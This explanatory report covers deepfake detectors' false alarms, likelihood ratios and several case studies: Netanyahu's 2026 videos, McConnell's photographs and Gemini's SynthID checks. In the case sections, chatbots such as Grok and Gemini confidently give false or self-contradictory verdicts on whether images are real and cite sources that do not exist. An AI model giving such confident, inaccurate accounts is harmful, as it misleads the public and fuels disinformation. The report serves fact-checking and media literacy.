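A more accurate detector still makes many false accusations when fakes are rare enough. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine items. If 1% of the items are fake, only about 48% of the items it flags are fake. As a rule of thumb, a detector that catches most fakes will make about as many false accusations as true ones when its false-positive rate equals the share of fakes.

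Early researchers expected a much lower share of fakes. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. At one in a million, the detector in the example from Jia and colleagues would wrongly flag about 10,000 videos for every fake in the collection. Fakes are surely far more common now, but anyone who runs a detector over every picture from a war will still soon have many genuine photographs labelled "fake".

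### Choosing the tool that gives the right answer

Somebody who wants to discredit one particular photograph doesn't need a large collection, because they can try several detectors. If the errors of the five audited tools were unrelated, the chance that all of them would pass a genuine photograph would be the product of their individual pass rates:

9/15 × 12/15 × 14/15 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.45

If the tools' errors are unrelated, at least one tool would therefore flag a genuine photograph about 55% of the time. Without that assumption, the figure for this test is still at least 40%. The tools made ten errors on 15 photographs, so between six photographs (40%, if the errors overlapped as much as possible) and ten (67%, if each fell on a different photograph) received at least one flag. Someone defending a forgery could find a favourable verdict even more easily, since Sightengine alone passed two-thirds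 of the heavily altered images.

This makes a posted verdict much weaker evidence. Every heavily altered image in the audit received at least one flag, so learning that "an AI detector" flagged a picture has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 (100% divided by 55%). It should raise a 10% suspicion to about 17%.

Even if the post names AI or Not, readers still need to know what the other four tools returned. At the audit's rates, again assuming unrelated errors, a flag from AI or Not alongside four "real" verdicts is about nine times as common for genuine photographs as for altered ones. Posting only the flag can make a 62.5% probability of alteration seem justified when the full set of results would support about 1%. These figures come from only 15 images of each kind, so they merely illustrate how much selective reporting can mislead.

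Types of tools also differ in their biases. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) had professional investigators try six publicly available tools on authentic, tampered and AI-generated images, without telling them which were which. The forensic analysis platforms caught most of the manipulated images but raised many false alarms, while the AI classifiers missed more of the manipulated images but raised fewer false alarms. The investigators' own judgments beat all six tools. Someone who wants a "fake" verdict can therefore make one more likely by choosing a forensic platform over an AI classifier.

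Somebody who dislikes a detector's verdict can also crop or recompress the picture and try again. In Bellingcat's early test of AI or Not, compression alone changed the verdict on seven of ten AI-made images.

### When detectors agree

Requiring several tools to agree guards against selective reporting, and it can work well. Ali combined four trained classifiers, including Hive, with OpenAI's reader for the SynthID watermark. At least one of the five flagged 28% of the 200 genuine photographs, but two or more flagged only 2%. Requiring two flags still caught 91.5% of the AI-made images, compared with 98% when one flag was enough. This raised the likelihood ratio for a positive result from 3.5 to about 46.

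The gain from a second detector depends on the two tools making different mistakes. Once the first has flagged a picture, the second's likelihood ratio is calculated only among pictures the first flagged. If both wrongly flag the same genuine photographs, that ratio is close to 1, and the second verdict adds almost no evidence.

In the audit, ScamAI's ratio is 2 and ZeroGPT's is 4.7. If their errors were unrelated, a flag from both would have a ratio of 9.3 and raise a 10% suspicion that a photograph was altered to 51%. But if the three genuine photographs ZeroGPT flagged were all among ScamAI's six, both tools would have flagged the same 3 of 15 genuine photographs and at most 12 of 15 altered ones. The ratio would then be at most 4, making a flag from both slightly weaker evidence than a flag from ZeroGPT alone. Blachez and colleagues did not publish which photographs each tool got wrong,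 so the true ratio could be between 4 and 9.3 or outside that range.

Different detectors are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because many developers train on similar public collections and build on the same general-purpose image networks. Two of the classifiers in Ali's larger test, on 2,000 genuine photographs, use a network called SigLIP2. One wrongly flagged 16.8% of the photographs and the other 5.5%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have flagged about 18 of the same photographs. Two classifiers wrongly flagged the same photograph in 33 cases, and nearly all of those must have involved this pair, because the third classifier wrongly flagged only one photograph. The overlap is moderate, but these were ordinary pictures, so it may not show how often errors overlap on disputed ones.

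The system in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combines five detectors, three of which depend on fine traces that compression removes. A heavily compressed picture can therefore mislead most of the detectors at once. The images that the system misclassified were more compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36 for the others.

Agreement among detectors that a picture is real can be weak evidence too. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, 222 of 600 AI-made images (37%) were each called real by at least 18 of 24 detector set-ups. Even if every genuine photograph got the same consensus, the likelihood ratio would be 0.37, which lowers a 50% suspicion that an image is AI-made only to 27%. If some genuine photographs didn't, the consensus would be weaker evidence.

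### Where the starting odds come from

The starting odds that a disputed item is fake differ from the share of fakes on the internet as a whole, because disputed items are not a random sample of what is online. Chandra and colleagues, for example, collected files that users had submitted for checking and files from X posts that users had flagged as possibly manipulated through Community Notes, a system for attaching corrections to posts.

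The share of fakes varies widely between such streams. According to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026), about one-third of the cases submitted to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force involve authentic media falsely called AI-generated. At most about two-thirds are therefore fakes, and probably fewer, since some cases stay unresolved.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that 24% of the fact checks the British organisation Full Fact published during the study period covered claims involving confirmed or suspected AI. Because Full Fact also checks claims that have nothing to do with pictures, this figure is a poor guide to the chance that a suspicious photograph is fake.

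Benchmarks are no guide at all. The fakes in *VendorBench-100* (2026) make up 79% of the test because its designers chose that share.

Viral items are an odd sample for another reason. A picture may become famous as a suspected fake because somebody ran it through a detector and posted the result. A reader can apply the detector's ratio to the share of fakes among similar news photographs, or start from the share of fakes among pictures that detectors have publicly flagged. Applying the ratio to the second share would count the same flag twice.

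What people know about a particular item usually matters more than these averages. For example, a second photographer's pictures of the same scene corroborate Erfan Kouchari's photographs from Tehran. If that corroboration leaves a 0.1% chance that the photographs are fake, a flag with a ratio of 15 raises it only to 1.5%. If an anonymous account had posted them without corroboration, and a reader put the chance of fakery at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 94%. These numbers are illustrative, but reasonable people often differ this widely in how much they trust a source.

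Kouchari worked for a state-affiliated outlet, and many people who saw his pictures already distrusted such outlets. anlen and Alimardani conclude that the fabricated heatmaps only had to confirm what those people suspected. If a reader is already 80% sure that a picture is fake, even ScamAI's weak ratio of 2 raises that confidence to 89%.

### Can anyone use the rule without knowing the starting odds?

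One objection is that the starting odds are guesses, so the final probability is also a guess, however precise it looks. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, Meester (2019) argues that a Bayesian analysis of a whole legal case is not feasible and that putting numbers on the starting probabilities raises serious problems. Meester still thinks Bayesian thinking can protect against particular errors of reasoning.

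Forensic science has a partial answer, which is for experts to report only the likelihood ratio. According to *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”*, the prior odds depend on everything outside the expert's own evidence, so assessing them would take the expert beyond their expertise. The judge or jury instead supplies the prior odds and multiplies them by the expert's ratio, as *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes. *Honey authenticity* proposes the same practice for laboratory reports on honey and stresses that a high ratio alone does not establish how probable the claim is.

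Deepfake detectors rarely report likelihood ratios. The *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* questions what a "70% synthetic score" means. It notes that many countries have adopted likelihood ratios as their standard for reporting this kind of evidence and urges developers to build detectors that produce them.

In *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, Guo, Li and Tang (2026) ran a face-forgery detector on thousands of labelled images and drew one curve for the scores of the real images and another for the scores of the fakes. The likelihood ratio for a new image is the height of the fake curve divided by the height of the real curve at that image's score. Real images clustered around 0.4 and fakes around 0.6, so a score of 0.6 from this detector is strong evidence of fakery, even though it looks inconclusive.

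The smoothed curves produced implausibly large ratios in score ranges where the team had few examples, so the team capped the ratio at about 98 in favour of "fake" and 231 in favour of "real". The table shows how different starting probabilities change with ScamAI's ratio of 2, AI or Not's 15 and the cap of 98.

| Chance of fakery before the verdict | After a flag with ratio 2 | Ratio 15 | Ratio 98 |
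|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 13% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 62.5% | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 67% | 94% | 99% |
| 2 in 3 | 80% | 97% | 99.5% |

A reader who can't settle on one row can work backwards from the result and ask how suspicious they would already have to be for a flag to make them 95% sure. They would have to be 90% sure already if the ratio is 2, 56% if it is 15, and 16% if it is 98. So the rule can be useful even to someone with only a vague idea of the starting odds. For example, a flag from AI or Not should not make a reader 95% sure if they are confident that their suspicion was below 50%.

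Even a ratio of 98 is modest by forensic standards. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* notes that the UK's Forensic Science Regulator reserves the phrase "much more probable" for ratios of 100 to 1,000. The article argues that such verbal scales are influenced too much by DNA evidence, which produces extremely high ratios, and reports much lower ratios for face identification.

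Reporting only the likelihood ratio still involves judgment. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* holds that the ratio is personal, because its two probabilities depend on what the person assigning them knows and assumes. On related grounds, Lund and Iyer have argued that Bayesian theory applies to a person's own decisions and doesn't justify passing an expert's ratio to someone else. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) reject that criticism in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*.

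With detectors, the harder problem is choosing suitable images for comparison. Guo and colleagues got good results on images like those used for calibration, where 9.2% of the real images had a ratio pointing towards "fake". On five collections that were new to the detector, its AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.78, and they concluded that the method needs more validation before practical forensic use. An expert calculating a ratio for a disputed photograph must compare it with a set of known real and fake pictures. If those pictures don't resemble the disputed one in age, compression and editing, the ratio can be as misleading as a raw score.

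## What happens when genuine footage is declared fake?

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a detector's verdict should change their mind. But in the best-documented disputes, many people who spread a false verdict already distrusted the picture, so it is hard to say how much difference the detector made.

### A burnt body, October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the official Twitter accounts of Israel and of Prime Minister Netanyahu's office posted a photograph of what Israel described as the burnt corpse of a baby. The free detector AI or Not rated the photograph as AI-generated, and people used the result to dismiss it.

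Hany Farid saw no signs that AI had created the photograph, according to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*. The article quotes an expert who called such false alarms a "second level of disinformation". The detector was still wrongly labelling the photograph as AI-generated when the article came out. Anyone who uploaded the photograph to check would have got the same false result, and might have taken it for independent confirmation.

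The flag was probably close to worthless as evidence. In Bellingcat's 2023 test, AI or Not flagged 30% of the genuine photographs and 30% of the compressed AI-made images. If those rates held for news photographs compressed by Twitter, the tool would have flagged real and fake ones equally often. The samples are tiny, so this is only a rough guide. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had both covered the tool, and readers may have trusted it more than its accuracy justified.

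Many people had reason to be suspicious before anyone ran a detector. Israel, President Biden and several news outlets had said that Hamas beheaded 40 babies. Nobody had published evidence of the beheadings, and the White House had fully withdrawn the claim, while Israel had partly withdrawn it. Someone who had followed this might well distrust the next picture from the Israeli government, but that distrust was not evidence that the picture was made with AI. A government can make false claims about a genuine photograph, and Farid's opinion didn't establish who the victim was or how they died. The detector's verdict let people turn a general distrust of Israel's account into a specific technical claim about one file.

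404 Media's report does not distinguish the people the verdict persuaded from those who would have rejected the photograph anyway. The record of the Netanyahu case is fuller and includes dates.

### Benjamin Netanyahu's videos, March 2026

Rumours of Netanyahu's death began before any of the disputed videos appeared. From February 28, 2026, when the US and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian state media and pro-regime accounts spread false reports that he and other senior Israelis had died, according to Nilsson-Julien in the Euronews article *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip*. By March 9, Deutsche Welle was already checking stories about his whereabouts. Klingberg (2026), in *Netanyahu theories spread online*, pointed out that Netanyahu had visited an airbase on March 3 and was not in Berlin.

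#### Six fingers

On March 12, the Israeli government's press office broadcast a Netanyahu press conference live. A freeze-frame from a low-resolution copy seemed to show six fingers on his right hand. Thompson (2026), in the Lead Stories fact-check *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, found the freeze-frame in an X post from the same day. Image generators have often drawn hands with extra fingers, so users concluded that AI had made the video, and therefore that Netanyahu was dead.

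An apparent sixth finger doesn't prove that a video is AI-generated, because a blurry still can show one on a real hand. An AI-generated video wouldn't prove that a leader is dead either, because an office could make one while the leader is alive. The full recording of Netanyahu's press conference shows five fingers on each hand. Thompson attributes the apparent sixth to a shadow on the side of the palm, and Tuquero, in *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, also blames a trick of the light.

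On March 13, Grok, the chatbot built into X, replied with great confidence that the video showed six fingers, "a classic AI artifact", and that searches had found no matching video from mainstream outlets. The original was on the press office's YouTube channel. Grok also gave the opposite answer, according to Free Press Journal, attributing the extra finger to shadows, the angle of the hand or the natural bulge of the palm. X users could therefore quote whichever reply suited them.

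The fullest account of the affair is *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), written for the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM. Chowdhury argues that fact-checkers had already disproved the six-finger claim when Grok revived it. The dates don't clearly support that order. Tuquero's fact-check draws on news reports from March 13, the day Grok replied, so Grok's reply may have come first.

#### The café video and its scores

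Netanyahu responded on March 15 with a video from the Sataf café in the Jerusalem Hills. He orders coffee, jokes that he is "dying for coffee" and holds up his hands so that viewers can count the fingers. The video made matters worse, because users went through it frame by frame. The table lists what they cited as proof that this video and the others were fake. The explanations come from Chowdhury, Nilsson-Julien and two checks by Thompson, the second of which is *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* (2026).

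| Video | What users cited as proof | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, press conference | A sixth finger | Light and shadow on the palm |
| March 15, café | Coffee that stays still in the cup, a pocket that jumps | Heavy video compression |
| March 15, café | Coffee stains that vanish | A jump cut |
| March 15, café | A receipt dated 2024 | Low-quality copies (sharper ones show 2026) |
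| March 15, café | Guards in face masks, as in the pandemic | Netanyahu's bodyguards have worn masks before to hide their identities |
| March 16, outdoors | A ring that disappears | Dropped frames or compression blur |
| March 19, live broadcast | A shirt cuff that comes into view | The jacket sleeve slides up when he extends his arm |

Some of these objections contradict each other. The café footage could not both date from the pandemic and have been generated by AI in March 2026. Different users made the two claims, but someone scrolling past both would just have seen a lot of objections.

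Users posted Hive's 96.9% score next to the clip. Pro-Iran and anti-Israel accounts claimed the score proved that Netanyahu had been killed, Blachez and colleagues report. A second score circulated in an X post from March 15, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?*, which said the new video was 78.9% likely to be AI-generated but did not name a tool in its text. The two scores are 18 points apart, but a reader who treats anything above 50% as "fake" would take them as two detectors agreeing.

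On March 16, within a day of the video's release, the Tasnim news agency, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps runs, published an article headed "New Video of Netanyahu Proves Fake". It listed supposed signs of fakery and included, as evidence, a screenshot of an X post with an AI detector's result. Nilsson-Julien does not name the detector.

Grok also got the café video wrong. Its replies called the video a deepfake, and one put it at 100%, according to *Benjamin Netanyahu’s Coffee Video Is AI-Generated, Claims Grok* (Amin, 2026). NDTV also reported the chatbot's label, so the claim reached people who had never asked Grok anything. Grok's reasons included static coffee and unnatural lip movements. Users had been complaining about the coffee, and Grok may have been repeating their posts. Euronews asked X why the replies were still up and got no answer.

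Community Notes on X also supported the doubters' claims. According to Chowdhury, notes about the café video repeated unfounded observations, and one on the outdoor video of March 16 cited the disappearing ring and called the footage fake. A reader who knew that the notes are meant to correct falsehoods had good reason to believe that note.

#### What better evidence showed

The most persuasive evidence that the café video was genuine came from outside the file. The café posted its own photographs and videos of the visit. PolitiFact compared Netanyahu's video with one that a design studio had posted in September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves. A forger would have had to reproduce a real interior accurately and get the café to cooperate. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told Nilsson-Julien that making the video with AI would have required the most advanced model ever to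 exist, and that nobody had offered proof of such a model.

BOOM sent the video to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passed it to three independent expert teams. The teams used lip-sync analysers, face-swap detectors, tools that look for inconsistent pixels or synthetic patterns in the frequency spectrum, and tools that examine how a person moves. Netanyahu's facial muscle and eye movements looked natural and consistent. None of the three teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation, and the overall verdict was that the video was very likely authentic.

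One kind of tool the experts used flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, which they put down to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They said the blurred background and smooth skin were probably caused by a phone's portrait mode. GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound, but two Northwestern University researchers, V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, got mixed results, as PolitiFact reports. They established that the date on the shop's terminal was in 2026.

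The specialists could examine what a tool had flagged and ask whether it had an ordinary explanation, but a viewer can't do that with a screenshot that shows only a score of 96.9%. The cause of Hive's score is still uncertain, and Hive has not explained it. Blachez and colleagues suspect a light edit, but portrait mode could also have caused it, and Hagin suggested that detectors in general can react to a hand held in an unusual position.

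The three teams examined only the café video. For the press conference, the full broadcast is strong evidence on its own. The explanation of the vanishing ring has weaker support, since it rests on Chowdhury's judgment that a dropped frame or compression blur almost certainly caused it.

#### Whether the correction caught up

Chowdhury writes that the experts' verdict made no difference because people online had already made up their minds. Later events partly support this. Netanyahu posted another video on March 17, with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and two days later users were still finding signs of AI in a live broadcast. Hagin told BOOM that when people learned they were wrong about the fingers, they moved on to the next supposed clue without reconsidering the rest of their analysis. Users also had new material to examine. Free Press Journal reports that doctored copies of the café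 video circulated in which somebody had allegedly changed the date on the cash register.

The corrections had a modest direct audience. A newsletter from Snopes, a fact-checking site, showed 21,541 views beside its article on the six fingers. Other outlets repeated the correction, so its total audience was much larger, but so was the rumour's, and no count exists of the people who saw both. Posts on X are also a poor measure of what people believed, because people persuaded by a fact-check would have little reason to post about it, while those still in doubt would keep looking for clues.

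#### What the score added to the rumour

The dates show that a detector did not start the affair. The death rumours began around February 28, the six-finger claim on March 12, and Grok's first reply came on March 13. Nobody could have run the café video through Hive before March 15, and the earlier suspicion is probably why somebody ran it.

Hive's score could still have done harm by persuading undecided people or by giving people who had already made up their minds something to cite. There is good evidence that detector results gave people something to cite, since accounts on X and then Tasnim used them this way. Showing that the score persuaded undecided people would require comparing people who saw it with similar people who saw only the rumour, and nobody has done this.

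Users also declared Netanyahu's broadcasts of March 12 and 19 and his outdoor video of March 16 fake. Accounts of those accusations mention fingers, a cuff and a ring as evidence, but no detector score. The comparison is crude, but the café video would very probably have been called fake even without Hive's score. The accusation might have reached fewer people, and news agencies would have had no score to report.

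Grok's role is harder to separate from the rumour. Chowdhury describes a feedback loop in which people doubt a video, Grok and Community Notes endorse the doubt, and people then quote the endorsement as proof. The sequence of events fits that description, but it also fits a simpler one in which Grok mostly reflected what X users were already posting. The published evidence can't establish how many people Grok convinced and how many already believed the video was fake before they asked it.

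### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell, July 2026

In July 2026, after a fake had appeared, people made much the same accusations about a genuine photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell as they had about Netanyahu's videos. They had no detector's verdict to support them.

Mitch McConnell, who is 84, went into hospital after an emergency call on June 14 and then largely disappeared from public view. On July 7, an X account posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support (Payne, 2026, *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*). It spread on X and Reddit. Snopes found that the picture carried Google's SynthID watermark, which OpenAI had begun adding to its images in May. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) dates the finding to July 8.

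TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still readable after users screenshotted and reposted the picture. Payne also points to visual inconsistencies common in AI images, so the verdict did not depend on the watermark alone. But if the forger had used a tool whose maker doesn't take part in the scheme, or OpenAI's a few months earlier, there would have been no SynthID watermark to find.

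On July 12, McConnell's office released a real photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao, holding a newspaper. A statement said he had fallen, briefly lost consciousness and later developed pneumonia. The conservative activist Laura Loomer and others replied that parts of the picture looked AI-generated. Other users said it dated from 2023, when McConnell was in hospital after an earlier fall.

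People used chatbot answers as evidence against the McConnell photo, as they had used a detector score in Netanyahu's case. Grok stated that the picture was "the exact same one" from McConnell's recovery in April 2023, and users posted similar answers that purportedly came from Google's AI search. McCullough (2026), in *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023*, found that none of these posts linked to a dated original. Photographs from May 2023 do show McConnell in the same red checked shirt, under a suit jacket at the Capitol, but the new picture was not a copy or an edit of those.

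McCullough found no trace of the photograph online before July 12. Matthew Stamm, who researches media forensics at Drexel University, analysed the pixels with a doctoral student, and Farid's team examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither team found evidence of AI. OpenAI's and Google's checkers detected no watermarks, though that rules out only those companies' own tools.

Stamm said there is no ironclad way to tell when a photograph was taken once it has been shared online, because sharing can change its metadata. The newspaper was better evidence of the date because it matched the sports section of that day's Washington Post.

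#### Manufactured proof

The doubters' favourite piece of evidence was the same newspaper. An X user posted what looked like a sharp close-up of it, full of garbled text. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, traced the text to an AI enhancer. The photograph on X measured only 713 by 660 pixels, far too few for a newspaper in one corner to be legible, and enlarging it only produced a bigger blur. Somebody had run that blur through the enhancer, which fills in plausible details whether or not they were there.

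Thompson could check the "enhanced" close-up against the real page, which had a photograph of a Texas A&M baseball player with gold chains bouncing around his neck. In the close-up, the chains had become something like grime on his skin, and the team logo on his helmet had become a mangled New York Yankees logo.

*Mitch McConnell resurfaces, sparking ludicrous conspiracy theories and AI-generated fakes* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a copy altered to give McConnell an extra finger. His left hand has four fingers and a thumb in the original, but the copy, showing five fingers and a thumb, appeared almost immediately as supposed proof that the original was AI-generated. Kennedy remarks that someone who hadn't seen the original might believe it.

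These altered copies could mislead someone using even a perfect detector. The detector would correctly flag the AI editing in the six-digit hand or the garbled newspaper, and the user could then post the result as a verdict on McConnell's genuine photograph. The earlier fake caused a similar mix-up. In Metabunk's *Mitch McConnell Hospital Bed Photo*, a forum discussion, one participant noted that the maker of a YouTube video had confused the genuine photograph with the July 7 image, which fact-checkers had already exposed. The video maker had applied a correct finding about the fake to the wrong picture.

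#### Doubt after the check

McCullough's article appeared on July 13. Two days later, TMZ's *Ilhan Omar Says Mitch McConnell Proof of Life Photo Looks Like A.I* (2026) reported that Omar, a Democratic member of Congress, was still not convinced that McConnell was doing well and asked why nobody had heard him speak. When his office released another photograph on July 27, the podcast host Jeff Yang questioned that one too, according to Raw Story's *Odd detail in new McConnell photo flagged by family friend* (2026).

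Some of this doubt was more about McConnell's health than about whether the photograph was real. A genuine photograph can still show little about how ill someone is, and Omar's question about McConnell's voice was reasonable. Stamm advised doubters to look for other pictures, but McConnell's office was then the only source. A second source might not have convinced many of them, since Netanyahu met much the same disbelief despite ample independent evidence from a café.

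The case suggests that a long absence and a recent fake can cause disbelief even without a detector. It is only one comparison, involving a different country and a different kind of rumour, but it fits the view that Hive's score was a minor cause of the disbelief Netanyahu met.

### A blur and a red circle in Georgia

The false alarm over the Georgian video, which was evidence in a case against protesters, seems to have come from the tool alone. Experts from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force examined the video in 2025 and concluded that the person who added the blur and the circle wanted to point out details relevant to the legal case, not to deceive.

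The people who received the false verdict therefore corrected it themselves. Wojciak and anlen do not report that anyone used the verdict in court or in public, or how the proceeding ended. If a lawyer had run the detector without the experts, the result could have helped the protesters by discrediting evidence against them. The same error on footage that protesters had filmed of the police would have helped the police. Blurring bystanders' faces and circling the important detail, both sensible things to do with evidence, caused the false verdict in this case.

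The correction also depended on someone looking at the video. Wojciak and anlen describe another case from 2025, in which a human rights group submitted extremely graphic footage and some of the experts chose not to watch it, relying only on the tools' output. Several tools happened to agree, but if one had reacted to an editing mark, those experts could not have noticed.

False accusations now create work for people who film genuine events. Sam Gregory, executive director of WITNESS, told BOOM that human rights groups use the response force to validate conflict footage in advance, because they assume somebody will call any damaging evidence AI-generated. The Georgian video shows that such a check can itself produce a false alarm, which the group then needs an expert to explain.

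### Google's watermark checker and five politicians

In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's public SynthID detector had marked five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said the results were wrong. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

This evidence that the images were genuine is weaker than in the other cases. A politician who had posted an AI-made picture might also deny it, and one who denies it honestly may not know that a staff member tidied up the background with an AI tool. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", which seems suitably cautious. Google's decision to change the detector is better evidence that something was wrong with it, though it doesn't prove that all five flags were errors. The label "made or edited" is also vague, because it covers both a picture of an invented event and a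 photograph from which someone removed a lamp-post.

Schenk (2026) raised a problem before Full Fact did. In July, the same month the watermark exposed the fake McConnell picture, *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* warned that the SynthID check in Google's Gemini chatbot consistently gave false positives and false negatives under certain conditions. The five images can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the rate also depends on how many images the tool got right.

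Even a few false positives from a watermark reader matter more than they would from Hive or ScamAI. Someone has to add a watermark deliberately, so users have reason to treat a positive result as close to proof, as Snopes correctly did with the hospital picture. A politician whose real photograph got the same result would have a harder time answering it than Netanyahu had answering Hive's.

There is no report of opponents using the five results against the politicians, so the harm in this case may have been slight. There is also no sign of a rumour that might explain the flags. If the checker had started a public row over one of these images, that would have been much clearer evidence of what a false verdict can cause by itself than anything in the Netanyahu affair.

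Google could correct its detector for everyone at once, which nobody could do for the claims on X. But an update only changes the tool's later answers, and anyone who saved a screenshot of an earlier result can still post it.

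## What happens when a fake passes or a tool contradicts itself?

When a fake passes as genuine, the person behind it usually keeps quiet, so the mistake can last until a fact-checker traces the picture's source. Someone whose genuine footage is called fake by a tool has a reason to object.

### Chatbots that vouched for fakes

In October 2025, many Filipinos were trying to find Elizaldy Co, a former congressman at the centre of a multibillion-dollar corruption scandal over flood-control projects. A picture on social media seemed to show him hurrying along a street in Portugal, raising a hand to block the camera. When people tracking him checked it with AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, it wrongly identified the picture as authentic. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, traced the picture to a web developer who had made it "for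 fun" with Nano Banana, the image generator in Google's own Gemini.

VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, exposed the fake with a reverse image search that led to a Facebook group for AI enthusiasts, where a user had posted the picture and its prompt on October 3. The prompt asked for the blur and shakiness of a rushed phone photo, which makes a fake more convincing. By October 6, other accounts were presenting the picture as a sighting. Posts by three users drew more than 85,700 reactions and 21,180 shares. The original poster, a developer, told AFP that he added an "AI generated" label to his post when he saw how many people had shared it, but a label on one post doesn't appear on copies posted elsewhere.

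Alon Yamin, the chief executive of Copyleaks, told AFP that chatbots learn mainly from language and lack the specialised visual understanding that detection requires. His company sells detectors, so he has an interest in this explanation, though it fits the errors. Google says it puts its SynthID watermark in everything its consumer AI products generate, so the Co picture probably had one. If so, either AI Mode didn't use a watermark reader or the reader missed the watermark.

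AFP found the same kind of error after deadly protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that autumn. Users shared a picture, made with Gemini, of men marching with flags and torches. Both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot misidentified it as a genuine picture of the protest. According to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani outlet, the authorities had cut off internet and mobile services in the region and warned local media not to cover the demonstrations. That probably left few real photographs to compare it with.

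Soch examined a torchlit picture from the same unrest, possibly the same one. One detector put the chance that AI had made it at 99.99% and another at 20.64%. The picture itself contained better evidence than either score. It had what looked like Gemini's diamond logo in one corner, and flames that seemed to come straight out of people's hands.

Chatbots also struggle with genuine photographs. Earlier in 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten news pictures by photojournalists. None correctly identified where the pictures came from, AFP reports.

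#### Full Fact's trial

AFP picked its examples because they were errors, so they don't show how common such errors are. Full Fact began a more systematic trial in February 2026. Its reporters put neutrally worded questions about claims they were checking to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models shortly before publishing each article, and asked again afterwards. They counted 39 major errors in five months, but Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

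The list does show that the chatbots accepted fakes more often than they rejected genuine media. In 14 of its 33 entries from before publication, at least one chatbot accepted a fabricated or edited picture or video as real, including a fake picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight and a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral. Grok made this mistake in 13 of the 14. Only one entry contains the opposite error, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro called footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. In ten more, a chatbot attached real pictures or footage to the wrong event. The imbalance is partly due to Full Fact's work, since fact-checkers mostly examine false claims, which gives chatbots few chances to reject a genuine picture.

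OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI said Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the files themselves. The objection about links is serious because a chatbot that gets only a link may never see the picture.

Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. That retest is weak evidence about breaking news, because Full Fact had published its articles by then and had already seen chatbots correct themselves by citing them. Every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after the fact-check appeared, but people who asked in the first hours had no fact-check to help them. Even later, two Gemini models still described an AI-made picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission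 as real, and Grok still described a fake human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

### Three answers about one arrest photograph

A chatbot connected to a watermark reader should do better than one without, because it can base its answer on a measurement. When Google began letting anyone upload a picture to Gemini and ask about SynthID, Google's watermark, Gizmodo called the check "actually really useful" and contrasted it with Grok, which often gets such questions wrong. In January 2026, The Intercept, an American news site, used the check on a picture from the White House.

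On January 22, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, where an Immigration and Customs Enforcement official is a pastor. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph on X of Levy Armstrong in handcuffs with a neutral expression. About half an hour later, the White House posted the same scene with tears running down her face. Vice President JD Vance reposted that version, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. It had about 2.5 million views by that afternoon, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

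The Intercept uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photograph to Gemini and asked whether SynthID detected Google's AI. Gemini replied that Google AI had likely generated or modified all or part of the first two, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. Based on that reply, The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* reported that somebody had used Google's tools.

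The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes what happened next. A few hours after publication, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked whether The Intercept could. The reporters tried again, and Gemini called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". Its reply didn't mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's photograph, not the one they had asked about.

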